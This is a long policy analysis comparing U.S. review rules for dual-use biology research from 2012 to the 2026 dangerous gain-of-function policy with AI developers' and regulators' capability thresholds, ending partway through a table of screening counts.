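# Risk-benefit review of dual-use biology research as a model for judging AI capabilities

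## How the United States reviews dual-use biology research

Before the United States government funds certain kinds of biology research, someone must judge whether the expected benefits justify the risk that the work causes an accident or helps someone do harm. The rules requiring this date from 2012, and officials have rewritten them several times, most recently in July 2026. Scientists, security experts and members of Congress have argued over them throughout. The rules cover a small part of biology, mainly experiments that could make a disease-causing organism more dangerous. Biologists have long had to ask whether a piece of knowledge does more to protect people or to endanger them, and developers of artificial intelligence now face the same question about their own systems.

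### What the terms mean

In arms control, *dual use* describes civilian technology that also has military uses. The National Research Council's *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004) pointed out that the techniques biologists use to understand life and cure disease could also be used to create new biological weapons. Even some of the methods behind live vaccines have offensive applications. The Council's committee thought it futile to restrict access to such techniques, as governments do with the material for nuclear bombs, because the equipment and know-how had already spread around the world. It also saw no way to specify in advance, in categorical terms, which subjects were legitimate. The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that outlaws germ weapons, instead distinguishes research by its purpose, allowing states to do research for peaceful or protective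 ends, but purpose is hard to infer from an experiment.

So much of biology is dual use in this loose sense that the label is too broad for selecting projects to review. Reviewers use a narrower category, *dual-use research of concern* (DURC), which is legitimate research whose results others could misapply, with little change, to cause serious harm. Federal advisers wrote the official definition in 2007, and *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) quotes it in full. The definition covers only results that could be "directly misapplied", which excludes findings that would need years of further development before they could hurt anyone. The danger must also be one that reviewers can reasonably anticipate, so they have to forecast the results of experiments that haven't been done yet.

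The phrase *gain-of-function research* has caused more trouble. Taken literally, it covers any work that gives an organism a new or stronger trait. Such changes also happen constantly in nature, according to *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress. Influenza viruses change as they copy themselves, which is one reason people catch flu repeatedly. The dispute is over the small subset of experiments that make pathogens more dangerous, and the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) sets out both sides. Supporters argue that viruses will keep mutating anyway, and that scientists who know which changes are dangerous can prepare vaccines and watch for outbreaks. Opponents doubt that the experiments lead to vaccines or treatments, think safer methods could teach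 much the same, and fear that an altered virus could start a pandemic if it escaped or was obtained by someone who meant harm.

At a Senate hearing in July 2021, Senator Rand Paul insisted that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, had paid for gain-of-function research in Wuhan. Anthony Fauci, who ran NIH's infectious disease institute, insisted that it had not. Epstein attributes the disagreement to their definitions of the term. Paul used the loose meaning, research that increased a virus's harmful properties, while Fauci used the narrow one, research that met the *trigger*, the rule for deciding whether a project needs special review. NIH had determined that the Wuhan work did not meet it.

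Reviewers also distinguish *biosafety* from *biosecurity*. Biosafety covers the practices and equipment that keep a pathogen from accidentally infecting a laboratory worker or escaping the building. Biosecurity concerns people who mean harm, so it covers theft, unauthorized access and deliberate release, and it applies to information as well as physical samples. The distinction matters for a risk-benefit review because measures that address one kind of risk may not address the other. A better-sealed laboratory, for example, doesn't stop someone from copying a published result.

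Much of biosafety is handled separately from risk-benefit review. NIH has had guidelines for genetic engineering since 1976, and its *Request for Comment* (2026) describes a draft policy, published that August, to replace them. The Federal Select Agent Program, a set of regulations with the force of law, controls who may hold the most dangerous pathogens and toxins ("select agents"). Risk-benefit reviews, by contrast, have mostly relied on the government's power to withhold money.

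### From seven "experiments of concern" to the 2026 policy

The 2004 National Academies committee found that no national or international body had the authority to weigh a proposed experiment's potential for misuse against its benefits before the work began. It named seven classes of "experiments of concern": those that would defeat a vaccine, make a pathogen resist treatment, make it more virulent, make it more transmissible, change which hosts it infects, help it evade detection, or turn an agent or toxin into a weapon. Under its proposal, local biosafety committees, about 400 of which already existed to review genetic engineering, would review such experiments first and pass the hard cases up to a national committee. Parker (2024), a former head of the Army's infectious disease laboratory, recalls in Senate testimony, *Statement for the Record*, that biologists came to call the list the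 "Seven Deadly Sins". Most policies since then have included a version of the list.

The committee also asked for a standing advisory board of scientists and security experts. The White House created one in 2005, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB). The board has no power to stop an experiment or a publication. Its influence has come through its reports. Parker singles out three, from 2007, 2016 and 2023, each of which supplied the ideas for the next round of federal policy.

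The government adopted the proposal in the board's 2007 report, which defined DURC, only after a scare over bird flu research. In late 2011 two research teams submitted papers on an H5N1 virus that they had altered so that it could spread between mammals. The board first advised the journals to withhold details, then changed its mind. The episode exposed the lack of any general policy for such work, and in March 2012 the government issued its first DURC policy. It required funding agencies to assess a project's risks and benefits, and review a plan to reduce the risks, if the project involved one of 15 listed agents and toxins, could produce one of seven listed effects, and met the DURC definition. A companion policy issued in September 2014 added duties for the universities and institutes where the research takes place.

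Between the two, in February 2013, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department, wrote a framework for H5N1 alone. According to Epstein, it had the same basic parts as the later policies on pandemic pathogens: a trigger, a set of principles that the project must satisfy, and a review by somebody above the agency that wants to fund it. HHS placed the review above the funding agency to reduce conflicts of interest, because an agency that has already picked out a proposal as good science is not the ideal judge of whether it is too dangerous.

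In 2014 leading federal laboratories reported that staff had shipped live anthrax bacteria by mistake, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus, and contaminated a mild flu culture with H5N1. None of these incidents involved enhanced pathogens, but they made assurances about containment harder to believe, and in October 2014 the White House paused funding for gain-of-function studies expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. NIH's infectious disease institute sent 18 letters to 14 institutions about projects it thought the pause covered.

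On the advisory board's recommendation, the White House issued guidance in January 2017 for a new kind of review that would allow the pause to end. Whether a project needed this review depended on the pathogen it was likely to produce, whereas review under the DURC policies depended on the organism the researcher started with. HHS put the guidance into practice that December as the *P3CO Framework* (short for "potential pandemic pathogen care and oversight"), under which it reviewed funding proposals expected to create, transfer or use "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens". Once this procedure was in place, HHS lifted its part of the pause. No other department adopted such a procedure, and Epstein notes that the 2014 pause therefore stayed in force elsewhere in government.

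By then there were two review systems, one for DURC and one for pandemic pathogens. In May 2024 the White House merged them into a single policy with two categories. Category 1 was DURC, and its list of agents grew from 15 to all 68 select agents plus most others in the two highest risk groups. Category 2 was research on a *pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential* (PEPP), the new name for a pathogen altered so that it is more able to cause a pandemic. Parker called the policy a step in the right direction, but also complex. It was 36 pages long with 85 more of guidance, while the P3CO document was six pages long.

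The 2024 policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. On May 5 the White House issued Executive Order 14292, which told the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), the president's science office, to revise or replace it within 120 days. The order also called for an immediate end to federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research" in countries of concern and in countries without adequate oversight, and for a suspension of such funding at home until the new policy was ready. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) points out that the order asked for a strategy to govern research that the government does not fund, which went further than any earlier policy. On May 7 NIH stopped accepting applications for such gain-of-function research and withdrew its notice on how to apply the 2024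 policy. Universities had already drawn up procedures for that policy. When GAO described the rules in January 2026, it still listed the older DURC policies and the 2017 guidance.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) supersedes the 2024 policy and the oversight set out in 2012, 2014 and 2017. It is dated July 20, although UCLA (2026), in a notice to its researchers, gives the issue date as July 28. The biggest change is that federal agencies may not fund *dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research* at all. Earlier policies required a review but did not predetermine its outcome. The new policy also drops the list of agents and defines the category by results, creates one review panel for the whole government, and bars federal money for life sciences research that involves countries or institutions of concern.

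ASM, the microbiologists' professional society, objected to the policy, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, a news report from the University of Minnesota's infectious disease center. ASM argued that the policy defines its categories broadly and that shutting down the research in them would weaken the country's response to future outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, wanted money for safer facilities and training instead. The policy does leave room for work that might come close to the prohibited category without entering it, and the review applies to that work.

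### One proposal under the 2026 rules

Suppose a virologist at a state university wants NIH money to learn which changes would let an animal virus infect people. She hopes to give laboratories that monitor outbreaks a list of warning signs, but one of her experiments might produce a virus with a wider host range than the natural one.

The researcher makes the first judgment before she applies. She has to decide whether her project is DGOF research, which means that it seeks, achieves or runs a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, such as a wider host range, and could have significant negative consequences for society. DGOF research can't receive federal money. A project that could only potentially lead to such an outcome, with the same possible consequences, is *potential DGOF research*, and an agency may fund it after an independent review. She concludes that her project is in this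 second category and signs an *attestation*, a written statement of whether the project meets the trigger. Colleagues with harmless projects also have to sign one, saying that theirs don't meet it. She also names the key people on the project and any foreign collaborators.

Next she goes to her university's *institutional review entity*, a committee of at least five people who know the science and have no conflict of interest. The policy encourages universities to include someone from the local community. She and the committee prepare an initial risk-benefit analysis together. A separate university official, the institutional contact, then certifies that the application is accurate and truthful before the proposal goes to NIH.

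NIH checks the attestations only on proposals it is considering for funding, and looks for risky projects that applicants failed to flag. If the virologist's proposal reaches that stage, NIH asks her and her committee for a full risk-benefit assessment and a risk mitigation plan. Under U.S. government policy, the plan must show how she will change the experiments so that no DGOF research takes place, rather than how she will carry out dangerous work safely. It must also include safeguards such as cybersecurity, restricted access to the laboratory and advance notice to journals. The virologist might have to redesign or drop the experiment that could widen her virus's host range.

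NIH forwards both documents to the *independent third-party review body*, the single federal panel. Its members must include officials and specialists in microbiology, medicine, biosafety, biosecurity, law enforcement, ethics and public health, among other fields, and intelligence and defense agencies can contribute what they know. The panel should answer within 90 days "to the extent practicable", or within 30 if senior officials request an expedited review because of a declared health or agricultural emergency or a critical national security need. It makes a recommendation based on the assessment and on the plans for keeping the project out of the prohibited category, and NIH then decides whether to fund the project. If NIH approves the grant, the virologist and her committee must accept the mitigation plan and any changes to the experiments from the panel's review as conditions of funding.

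Review continues after the project is funded. At least once a year, the university committee checks that the researcher is following the plan and that the plan still fits the work, and it sends any changes to NIH for approval. If the risk rises, she is supposed to halt the research and notify the committee, the institutional contact and NIH. If the project may have become actual DGOF research, she has to stop at once and report within 24 hours. Projects that never went to the panel get some checking too. Researchers with federal money must keep evaluating their work and halt it if it starts to look like potential DGOF research. The panel may audit up to a quarter of the "no" attestations each year, and OSTP and other agencies may review a sample of studies to see whether funders apply the policy consistently.

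The government has less power over research it doesn't fund. A university with any federal life sciences funding must check all its life sciences projects, including those that a company or foundation pays for, against the definitions and report the risky ones once a year. The government strongly encourages organizations with no federal funding to do the same but doesn't require it. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate by the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific that about a quarter of American research on human pathogens takes place in the private sector. According to a footnote in the policy, stopping DGOF research everywhere would take further legislation.

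Most of this procedure is not yet in place. The policy gives agencies 90 days, until October 18, 2026, to set up the panel. It gives two different deadlines for their guidance to universities, 180 days in one passage and 120 in another. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the notice that announced the policy to grant holders, uses the 120-day deadline, which falls in mid-November. Potential DGOF research is paused until both the guidance and the panel are in place, and until then a real version of the virologist's proposal could not be reviewed.

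### How developers and governments judge an AI capability

AI developers have built a looser procedure. Before a company releases a new model, and sometimes during training, its staff and outside specialists test what the model can do in areas such as biology and cyberattack. Some tests are exam questions, and others are long practical tasks in a simulated setting. Others measure *uplift*, how much better people perform a task with the AI system than with the tools they already had. The company compares the results with its *capability thresholds*, the levels of ability at which it has said stronger safeguards are required. Those safeguards can include training the model to refuse certain requests, monitoring customers' use, restricting access, and protecting the model from theft. The company's leaders then decide whether to release the model, and to whom. Government bodies such as the UK's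 AI Security Institute also test some models, largely by agreement with the developers.

A threshold shows how capable an AI system has become, but not whether the capability raises or lowers overall risk, which is harder to judge when the capability is dual-use. A model that finds flaws in software helps both the people who repair them and the people who use them to break in, and the balance depends on who gets the model first and what each side could already do without it. Biology is one of the closest precedents because its reviewers have had to weigh harm and benefit and reach a single verdict on each project, with grant funding at stake. The two fields have also begun to overlap. The 2026 policy doesn't cover purely computational biology unless a country or institution of concern is involved, but it applies once someone proposes to make a dangerous organism that a computer helped design.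 OSTP is also to convene a group to monitor AI's effects on the life sciences. In September 2026, RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) proposed criteria for DGOF research that are objective enough for either human experts or AI systems to apply.

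## Deciding which research or capabilities must be reviewed

A virologist who wanted NIH money had to decide whether her project met the criteria for review before anyone else looked at it. Those criteria were different in 2013, in 2018 and under the policy that was due to start in 2025. In 2013 she would first have checked whether her virus was on a list. In 2026 she has to predict how her experiment could change the virus and what effect that virus could then have on society.

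### The wording of the four triggers

The 15 agents and toxins listed in the first DURC policy, which the United States Government issued in 2012, included Ebola virus, the anthrax bacterium, highly pathogenic bird flu and smallpox virus. Officials picked the ones they thought carried the greatest risk of deliberate misuse. No coronavirus was among them. A project that involved a listed agent also had to produce, aim to produce, or be "reasonably anticipated to produce" at least one of seven effects:

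1. making the agent's consequences more harmful;
2. disrupting immunity or a vaccine's effectiveness "without clinical or agricultural justification";
3. making the agent resist useful drugs or preventive treatments, or helping it evade detection;
4. increasing its stability, its transmissibility or the ability to disseminate it;
5. altering its host range or its tropism (the hosts or tissues it infects);
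6. making a host population more susceptible to it;
7. generating or reconstituting an eradicated or extinct agent that was on the list.

Finally, the work had to meet the definition of DURC, which required that someone could "directly" misapply the results. The 2014 policy for universities used the same 15 agents and seven effects, according to *Discerning dangerous gain of function* (Godbold, Sharkey and colleagues, 2026), a review that compares the triggers used since 2012.

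The P3CO Framework of 2017 applied to proposals "reasonably anticipated to create, transfer, or use enhanced potential pandemic pathogens", and it had no list of agents. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) quotes its definitions. A potential pandemic pathogen had to be "likely highly transmissible and likely capable of wide and uncontrollable spread" among people. It also had to be "likely highly virulent" and likely to cause significant illness or death. A virus that met only one of these conditions, such as one that spread easily but caused only a mild cold, would not qualify. An *enhanced* pathogen resulted from an increase in transmissibility or virulence. Pathogens circulating in nature or collected from it didn't count as enhanced, however dangerous they were.

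The United States Government (2024) kept both kinds of trigger and expanded them. Category 1 still combined listed agents with listed effects, but it now listed nine effects and, by Godbold and colleagues' count, more than 100 agents. Institutions had to assess what containment an unclassified agent needed, and the policy covered the agent if it needed one of the two highest levels. The agent list left out some well-known pathogens, including HIV and the tuberculosis bacterium. The policy also loosened the definition of DURC to include results that someone could misuse with "no, or only minor, modification".

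Research had to meet three conditions to fall into Category 2. First, it had to involve a pathogen with pandemic potential, or be reasonably anticipated to turn another pathogen into one. Second, it had to make the pathogen more transmissible, more virulent or better at evading immunity in humans, or else generate, use or transfer an extinct pandemic pathogen or an enhanced one that reviewers had already identified. Third, the result had to be one that might seriously threaten public health, the capacity of health systems or national security. The pathogen itself could be less dangerous than under the 2017 definition, because "moderate to severe disease" was now enough. Surveillance, vaccine production and tests of antiviral drugs typically fell outside the category. A project that met the definitions of both categories went into Category 2.

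The 2026 policy restores the seven effects of 2012 almost word for word and removes the list of agents. The U.S. government defines DGOF research as work with a biological agent that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of these effects and that "could result in significant negative societal consequences". Potential DGOF research is work that "could potentially result in" one of the effects and could have the same consequences. *Biological agent* covers any microorganism, infectious material or toxin that can harm a person, animal, plant or other living thing, or spoil food, water or equipment.

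Two smaller edits widen the list of effects further. It now includes disrupting immunity even when the researcher has a clinical or agricultural reason for doing so, and bringing back any extinct agent.

Because the category of agents is so wide, the policy has to rely mostly on the phrase about societal consequences to narrow what it covers. The policy defines these consequences as substantial damage to one or more critical areas, such as public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment. Its examples are a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system, and trade losses in an important farm commodity. The damage can include an *information hazard*, which is harm that comes from what people learn. A footnote adds that when research contributes to a vaccine or treatment, that benefit "should be weighed against" the consequences. Because the footnote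 is attached to the definition of the banned category, a researcher may have to weigh some risks and benefits to find out whether her project is eligible for a risk-benefit review.

### How likely is "reasonably anticipated"?

Each trigger depends on a forecast of an experiment's results, so it must specify how likely a dangerous result has to be. From 2012 until 2024, the policies used the phrase "reasonably anticipated" without defining it, an omission GAO criticized in January 2023. Under the P3CO Framework, the department's reviewers could look only at proposals that a funding agency referred to them (three by September 2022), so review depended on how the agency interpreted the phrase. The framework cited examples in a 2016 report by the federal biosecurity advisory board, but GAO found that they repeated the definition and gave no standard for applying it.

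GAO interviewed nine experts and an organization of biosafety officers. One expert said that some people could take the phrase to mean that an enhanced pathogen was more likely than not, and others that it was certain. Officials at HHS and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention agreed that the wording allowed for subjective interpretation. NIH officials called the criteria well defined, but NIH's own infectious disease institute had written separate guidance telling its staff to err on the side of inclusion when deciding whether to refer a proposal. GAO took this as a sign that the criteria weren't clear enough and recommended that HHS develop and document a standard. As of March 2025, GAO still listed the recommendation as open.

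Under the White House's 2024 policy, an outcome was "reasonably anticipated" if people with relevant expertise would expect it "to occur with a non-trivial likelihood". They didn't need high confidence that it would happen, but the policy excluded experiments where it was "technically possible, but highly unlikely". The outcome therefore didn't have to be certain, or even more likely than not. The policy didn't give a number, so two experts could still disagree about whether a chance of one in a hundred is trivial.

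The 2026 policy reuses this definition almost word for word, but for a different phrase, "has the potential". That phrase appears in the rules on which universities must set up a review committee and when researchers must halt their work, but not in the definitions of the two research categories. The definition of the banned category uses "substantial risk", which is never defined, and the definition of the review category uses "could potentially result in". Readers could naturally take "could potentially" to mean the same as "has the potential", though nothing in the policy confirms this.

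Suppose experts put the chance of the virologist's experiment widening her virus's host range at one in a million. That is presumably "highly unlikely", and she needs no review. If they put it at one in five, the likelihood is clearly non-trivial and her project is at least potential DGOF research, provided the consequences could be serious enough. She can't tell from the text whether one in five is also a substantial risk, which would bar the project from funding. The 2026 policy partly provides the standard GAO asked for at the lower boundary, between ordinary research and research that needs review, but it gives no standard for the upper boundary, between research that needs review and research that can't be funded, where a mistake would have greater consequences.

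Under the halting rule, a researcher whose project hasn't been to the federal panel should stop if the work "has the potential to meet the definition of potential DGOF research". Taken literally, this covers any work with a non-trivial chance of meeting a definition that is itself about what could happen. A cautious university lawyer could stop a lot of work on that basis.

The 2024 definition also considers the likelihood of an outcome separately from its severity, a problem that more precise wording wouldn't fix. A one-in-ten-thousand chance of creating a pandemic virus may deserve more attention than an even chance of making a crop fungus resistant to one fungicide. Yet an expert could reasonably call the pandemic virus highly unlikely and dismiss it before anyone considers severity.

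### Five cases

The triggers differ most on work that their drafters weren't thinking about. Of the five cases here, three are real experiments:

- **Mousepox.** In 2001, Australian scientists reported that a mousepox virus they had altered to make mice infertile, as a way of controlling pests, instead killed mice, including some that had been vaccinated.
- **Bird flu.** The teams behind the H5N1 papers of 2011 wanted to learn whether natural strains might also come to spread between mammals.
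- **Horsepox.** A Canadian team with company funding rebuilt horsepox virus, a relative of smallpox thought to be extinct in nature, in pursuit of a safer smallpox vaccine. It published the work in 2018, and critics worried that it showed others that smallpox could be rebuilt too.

Mirror organisms don't exist yet. They would be made from mirror images of the molecules in natural life, and scientists have warned that immune systems might fail to recognize them. The last case is a computer model that designs new biological agents without any laboratory work.

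The verdicts below are interpretations of each trigger's wording. They ignore when and where the work was done and who funded it. In most of these cases, no agency has ruled.

| Case | 2012 and 2014: listed agent and effect | 2017: enhanced potential pandemic pathogen | 2024: Categories 1 and 2 | 2026: outcome and societal consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mousepox result | Misses it: unlisted virus | Misses it: no expected spread in people | Misses it, though institutions may review voluntarily | Outcome fits; depends on the consequences |
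| Bird flu transmissibility | Catches it | Catches it | Catches it, in Category 2 | Catches it and bars funding |
| Horsepox reconstruction | Misses it: unlisted virus | Misses it: not a pandemic pathogen | Misses it: not among the extinct pathogens named | Outcome fits; depends on the consequences |
| Mirror organisms | Misses them: unlisted | Probably misses them | May catch them, if they need high containment | Catches them: a footnote names them |
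| Computational design model | Misses it, unless the work involves a listed agent | Misses it: no pathogen | Encourages voluntary oversight | Exempts it, unless a country or entity of concern takes part |

Every trigger covers the bird flu experiments. That is a modest achievement, because the 2012 policy came out while those experiments were still being debated, and everyone who has drafted a trigger since has had them in mind. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, a commentary that welcomes the new policy, the virologist Wain-Hobson (2026) names the experiments as the kind of work it prohibits.

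The mousepox result is a harder case for these policies. The virus doesn't threaten people, so the concern was that others might learn from it and try the same thing on smallpox. Only the 2026 wording covers an unlisted animal virus for that reason, through the information hazard clause, and reviewers would still have to agree that the knowledge could do serious damage. The scientists also didn't expect the result, so a trigger that depends on a forecast would have missed it at the proposal stage. The 2012, 2024 and 2026 policies all cover work that produces a listed effect, whether or not anyone foresaw it, but by then the altered virus exists and several people know how it behaves.

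A few words in a policy can determine whether an experiment must be reviewed, as the horsepox experiment shows. The 2012 policy didn't cover it, even though "reconstituting an extinct agent" seems to describe it exactly, because the policy covered only extinct agents on its own list, which included smallpox but not horsepox. The 2024 policy moved extinct pathogens into Category 2, where they had to have pandemic potential, and a footnote named only the two forms of smallpox virus and the 1918 flu. The 2026 policy covers any extinct agent.

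Mirror organisms show the most obvious weakness of a list, since officials are unlikely to list an organism that nobody has made. General wording about outcomes may not clearly cover them either. The 2026 policy refers to enhancing "the harmful consequences of the biological agent", but a mirror organism might not be an enhanced version of anything. The policy therefore has a footnote, in effect a list with one entry, so that reviewers don't have to work out for themselves that mirror organisms count.

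The 2026 policy's wording is more permissive about computational work than that of the 2024 policy it replaced. The 2024 policy encouraged, but did not require, institutions to oversee computer models that could directly enable the design of a PEPP or a novel agent, regardless of who funded the models, and to plan how to share the results responsibly. The 2026 policy drops this advice and exempts purely computational research, even models that design new agents. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the policy alludes to the risks of AI but doesn't ban its use in hazardous projects.

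The exemption makes sense if the danger arises in the laboratory. A design on a computer can't infect anyone, and the trigger applies to anyone who later tries to build it with federal money. The exemption works less well if the developers publish the model, because the person who builds the design may be somewhere the policy doesn't apply.

### Lists and outcomes

A list is easy to apply because a researcher, and anyone who audits her, can tell whether there is anthrax in her freezer. Godbold and colleagues point out another advantage of the old list. All 15 agents were already under the Federal Select Agent Program, so the scientists who had to apply the seven effects were used to assessing biological risks and dealing with government overseers. The P3CO Framework extended the judgment to a wider group, which the review describes as a greater challenge for both scientists and funding agencies.

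Biology changes faster than lists of agents do. Officials could keep adding agents, and the 2024 policy put its list in a guidance document that they could revise every two years. But adding a new pathogen may be most disruptive during an outbreak, when the need is most urgent. HHS officials told GAO that putting the virus that causes COVID-19 on the select agent list would have burdened the facilities diagnosing and treating patients with reports and inspections during the pandemic. The law allowed HHS to waive those requirements for only 60 days.

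Godbold and colleagues also give some evidence of how much a list can miss. They found 20,099 papers that used "gain of function" in the title or abstract, most about human genes rather than microbes. After excluding reviews, commentary and papers on resistance to antimicrobial drugs, they judged that only 15 described experiments with one or more of the seven effects. Twelve of those concerned viruses or bacteria, and none of the twelve involved a select agent. Since every agent on the 2012 list was a select agent, the 2012 trigger would have missed all twelve.

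This doesn't obviously count against the list, though. The pathogens in those papers included rotavirus, hepatitis C virus and the bacterium that causes syphilis, and the review doesn't claim that any of the experiments could have caused a catastrophe. Someone who wants to require review only for potential disasters might be glad that the list left them out. The figures do show that the effects alone would cover research on agents well beyond those that worried officials in 2012.

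An experiment on drug resistance shows the same problem more clearly. The experiment, one of those the review sets aside, made baker's yeast resistant to a drug in order to study how resistance develops. If the drug is useful, this looks like the third outcome in the 2026 definition, and yeast arguably qualifies as a biological agent because it can spoil food. The project falls outside the definition only because nobody would expect it to damage society. That is surely the right result, but the researcher has to rely on the vaguest part of the definition to reach it. *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*, an earlier article arguing for a more precise term, notes that even growing cells in a dish gives them a chance to mutate and gain a function. It would concentrate on four changes in pathogens: a wider host range, greater transmissibility, greater ability to cause disease, and escape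 from medical countermeasures.

Microbiologists object to the 2026 definitions mainly because they are broad and unclear. ASM (2026) criticizes their breadth and calls the line between DGOF and potential DGOF research "ambiguous as written". It also argues that the policy labels as dangerous some work that scientists have been doing in compliance with strict safety rules. When unclear definitions come with heavy penalties, researchers have a reason to avoid any work that might be covered. A month before the policy came out, Godbold and colleagues thought that uncertainty over the same seven effects was probably already making scientists hesitate to propose important work on how diseases spread.

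In announcing the policy, the government says that a "single, clear standard" now replaces policies that were "complex and subjective". Bhattacharya (2026), in his statement as director of NIH, *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, calls the risk-based approach a paradigm shift and says it brings stronger enforcement and accountability. The best reason for dropping the list of agents is probably Wain-Hobson's, that no number of lists can cover everything biology will produce.

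The government's claim about complexity is sound, because one policy is easier to follow than three. Its claim about subjectivity is much weaker. GAO's complaint in 2023 was about the P3CO Framework, the one trigger with no list of agents, and the 2026 policy extends that kind of judgment to every biological agent. Some of this breadth may matter less in practice. *The American Academy of Microbiology discusses gain-of-function research of concern* (Casadevall, Imperiale and colleagues, 2023) reports that scientists with varied views agreed at a workshop that such research is a very small fraction of biology. But every federally funded life scientist still has to read the definition and decide whether it applies to their work.

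Describing the outcomes in detail can make an outcome trigger easier to apply without narrowing its reach. Godbold and colleagues propose using a catalog of genetic sequences known to help microbes cause disease, with a description of what each one does to its host. A reviewer could then start from documented functions. They admit that nobody can predict from a pathogen's genome alone whether it could cause a pandemic. RAND's proposed criteria have the same aim as the catalog. People would still need to update both as biology advances.

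Companies that make DNA to order are about to face the same change. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026), a lawyer's commentary, reports that from October 13 a federal screening standard will require them to catch sequences based on what they do rather than on their resemblance to something on a government list. As of October 2, the government hadn't issued the guidance it had promised on how to do this.

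### What triggers extra scrutiny of an AI model

AI rules involve the same choice. Some laws decide which models to cover by *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and its developer must then assess and reduce those risks. California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

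A compute threshold, like a list of pathogens, is simple to check. A developer can add up the computing a model will need before training begins, whereas capability thresholds can't be applied that early because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist. But compute is a cruder measure than a list. Anthrax is listed because it kills people, while a large training run is only evidence that a model will be capable in general. The threshold will therefore catch large models that are harmless, and it can miss a small model trained on especially dangerous data or one that becomes more capable after training because somebody gives it better tools or more time to work on a problem. It also becomes outdated, as a list does, because developers keep learning to get the same ability from less computing. The European Commission can respond to these problems by adjusting the EU's threshold or designating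 models that fall below it.

OpenAI defines its thresholds by outcomes. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles severe risks, a model reaches *High* capability if it could amplify existing pathways to severe harm and *Critical* if it could introduce unprecedented new ones. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which is much more specific than "significant negative societal consequences". In biology, High means giving meaningful help to people with only basic training who want to create a known threat, and Critical includes enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. In cybersecurity, High covers removing the bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks, and Critical covers finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

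Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches *CB-1* if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain known weapons and use them to cause catastrophic damage. *CB-2* covers novel weapons that could cause far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19, and the people helped could be a team with expert support and moderate resources.

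Unlike the biology triggers, these thresholds specify who is getting the help. The 2017 definition applies to a pathogen regardless of who made it. To decide whether a model reaches CB-1, the developer has to measure or estimate how much more a person with limited training could do with the model than without it. Specifying the user makes the threshold more relevant to actual risk, but it also leaves gaps between the categories. On a strict reading, a model that greatly speeds up a trained microbiologist's work on a known agent might reach neither CB-1, which is about people with basic backgrounds, nor CB-2, which is about novel weapons.

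The company thresholds also depend on a list of subjects. OpenAI applies High and Critical only in the areas it tracks. Its 2025 framework tracked biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and removed persuasion, which OpenAI had tracked until then. Much like the 2012 DURC policy, the framework lists a few subjects and describes the dangerous effect within each, so it also fails to cover anything off the list. The words "meaningful" and "significantly" leave as much to interpretation as the policy's "reasonably anticipated" did, and the company that wants to release the model is the first to interpret them.

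The computational design model, the last of the five cases, could avoid review under nearly all of these rules. Specialized biology models have generally needed far less computing than the leading general-purpose ones, so such a model could fall below the thresholds in both laws. If a university laboratory built it, OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds wouldn't apply, since each company's policy covers only its own models. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a much lower compute threshold, 10<sup>23</sup> operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The exemption in the 2026 biology policy would usually allow federal funding for the model.

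## Who identifies the cases, and how many they find

Even a carefully worded trigger depends on someone noticing that a project meets it. The American rules have always left this to people with a stake in the project. The researcher flags it, her institution confirms or corrects her judgment, and the funding agency refers the project for special review. Independent experts review it last, and under the P3CO Framework they couldn't look for cases that nobody had sent them.

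### How a case drops out

Researchers know their own experiments best, but those who flag one face extra paperwork, delay and perhaps a lost grant, while a rival who keeps quiet about similar work avoids these problems. They may also not see the danger. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* (Rappert, 2014) cites many studies in which few practicing scientists were aware that others could use their work to do harm. Researchers' plans can also change after they receive funding, so an application that was accurate may no longer describe the work.

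Her institution could correct her, but it receives part of many grants to cover running costs, and its committee members are her colleagues. Universities have reason to be careful, since a scandal would hurt them far more than losing one grant. But their biosafety committees' expertise is mostly in containment, and Rappert notes that critics doubt whether they can judge what a hostile reader might do with a result.

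The agency has wanted to fund the project since its peer reviewers rated the science highly. NIH's infectious disease institute had made every P3CO referral up to September 2022. A program officer there picked out proposals that might qualify, and then a committee within the institute decided which to refer. GAO reports that a committee of NIH officials reviewed research done in NIH's own laboratories. NIH didn't require that committee to check for enhanced pandemic pathogens until September 2022, almost five years after the framework began.

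### What the reviewers found

Rappert, a sociologist at the University of Exeter, gathered most of the counts below. The last row comes from HHS, which publishes a list of the projects it reviewed under P3CO.

| Who screened | Period | What they screened | Flagged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Society for Microbiology journals | After the journals adopted guidelines in 2003 | A sample of 16,000 manuscripts | 3 | Extra biosecurity review |
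| Wellcome Trust, a British research funder | To the end of 2006 | Grant applications | 3 | None judged a concern on balance |
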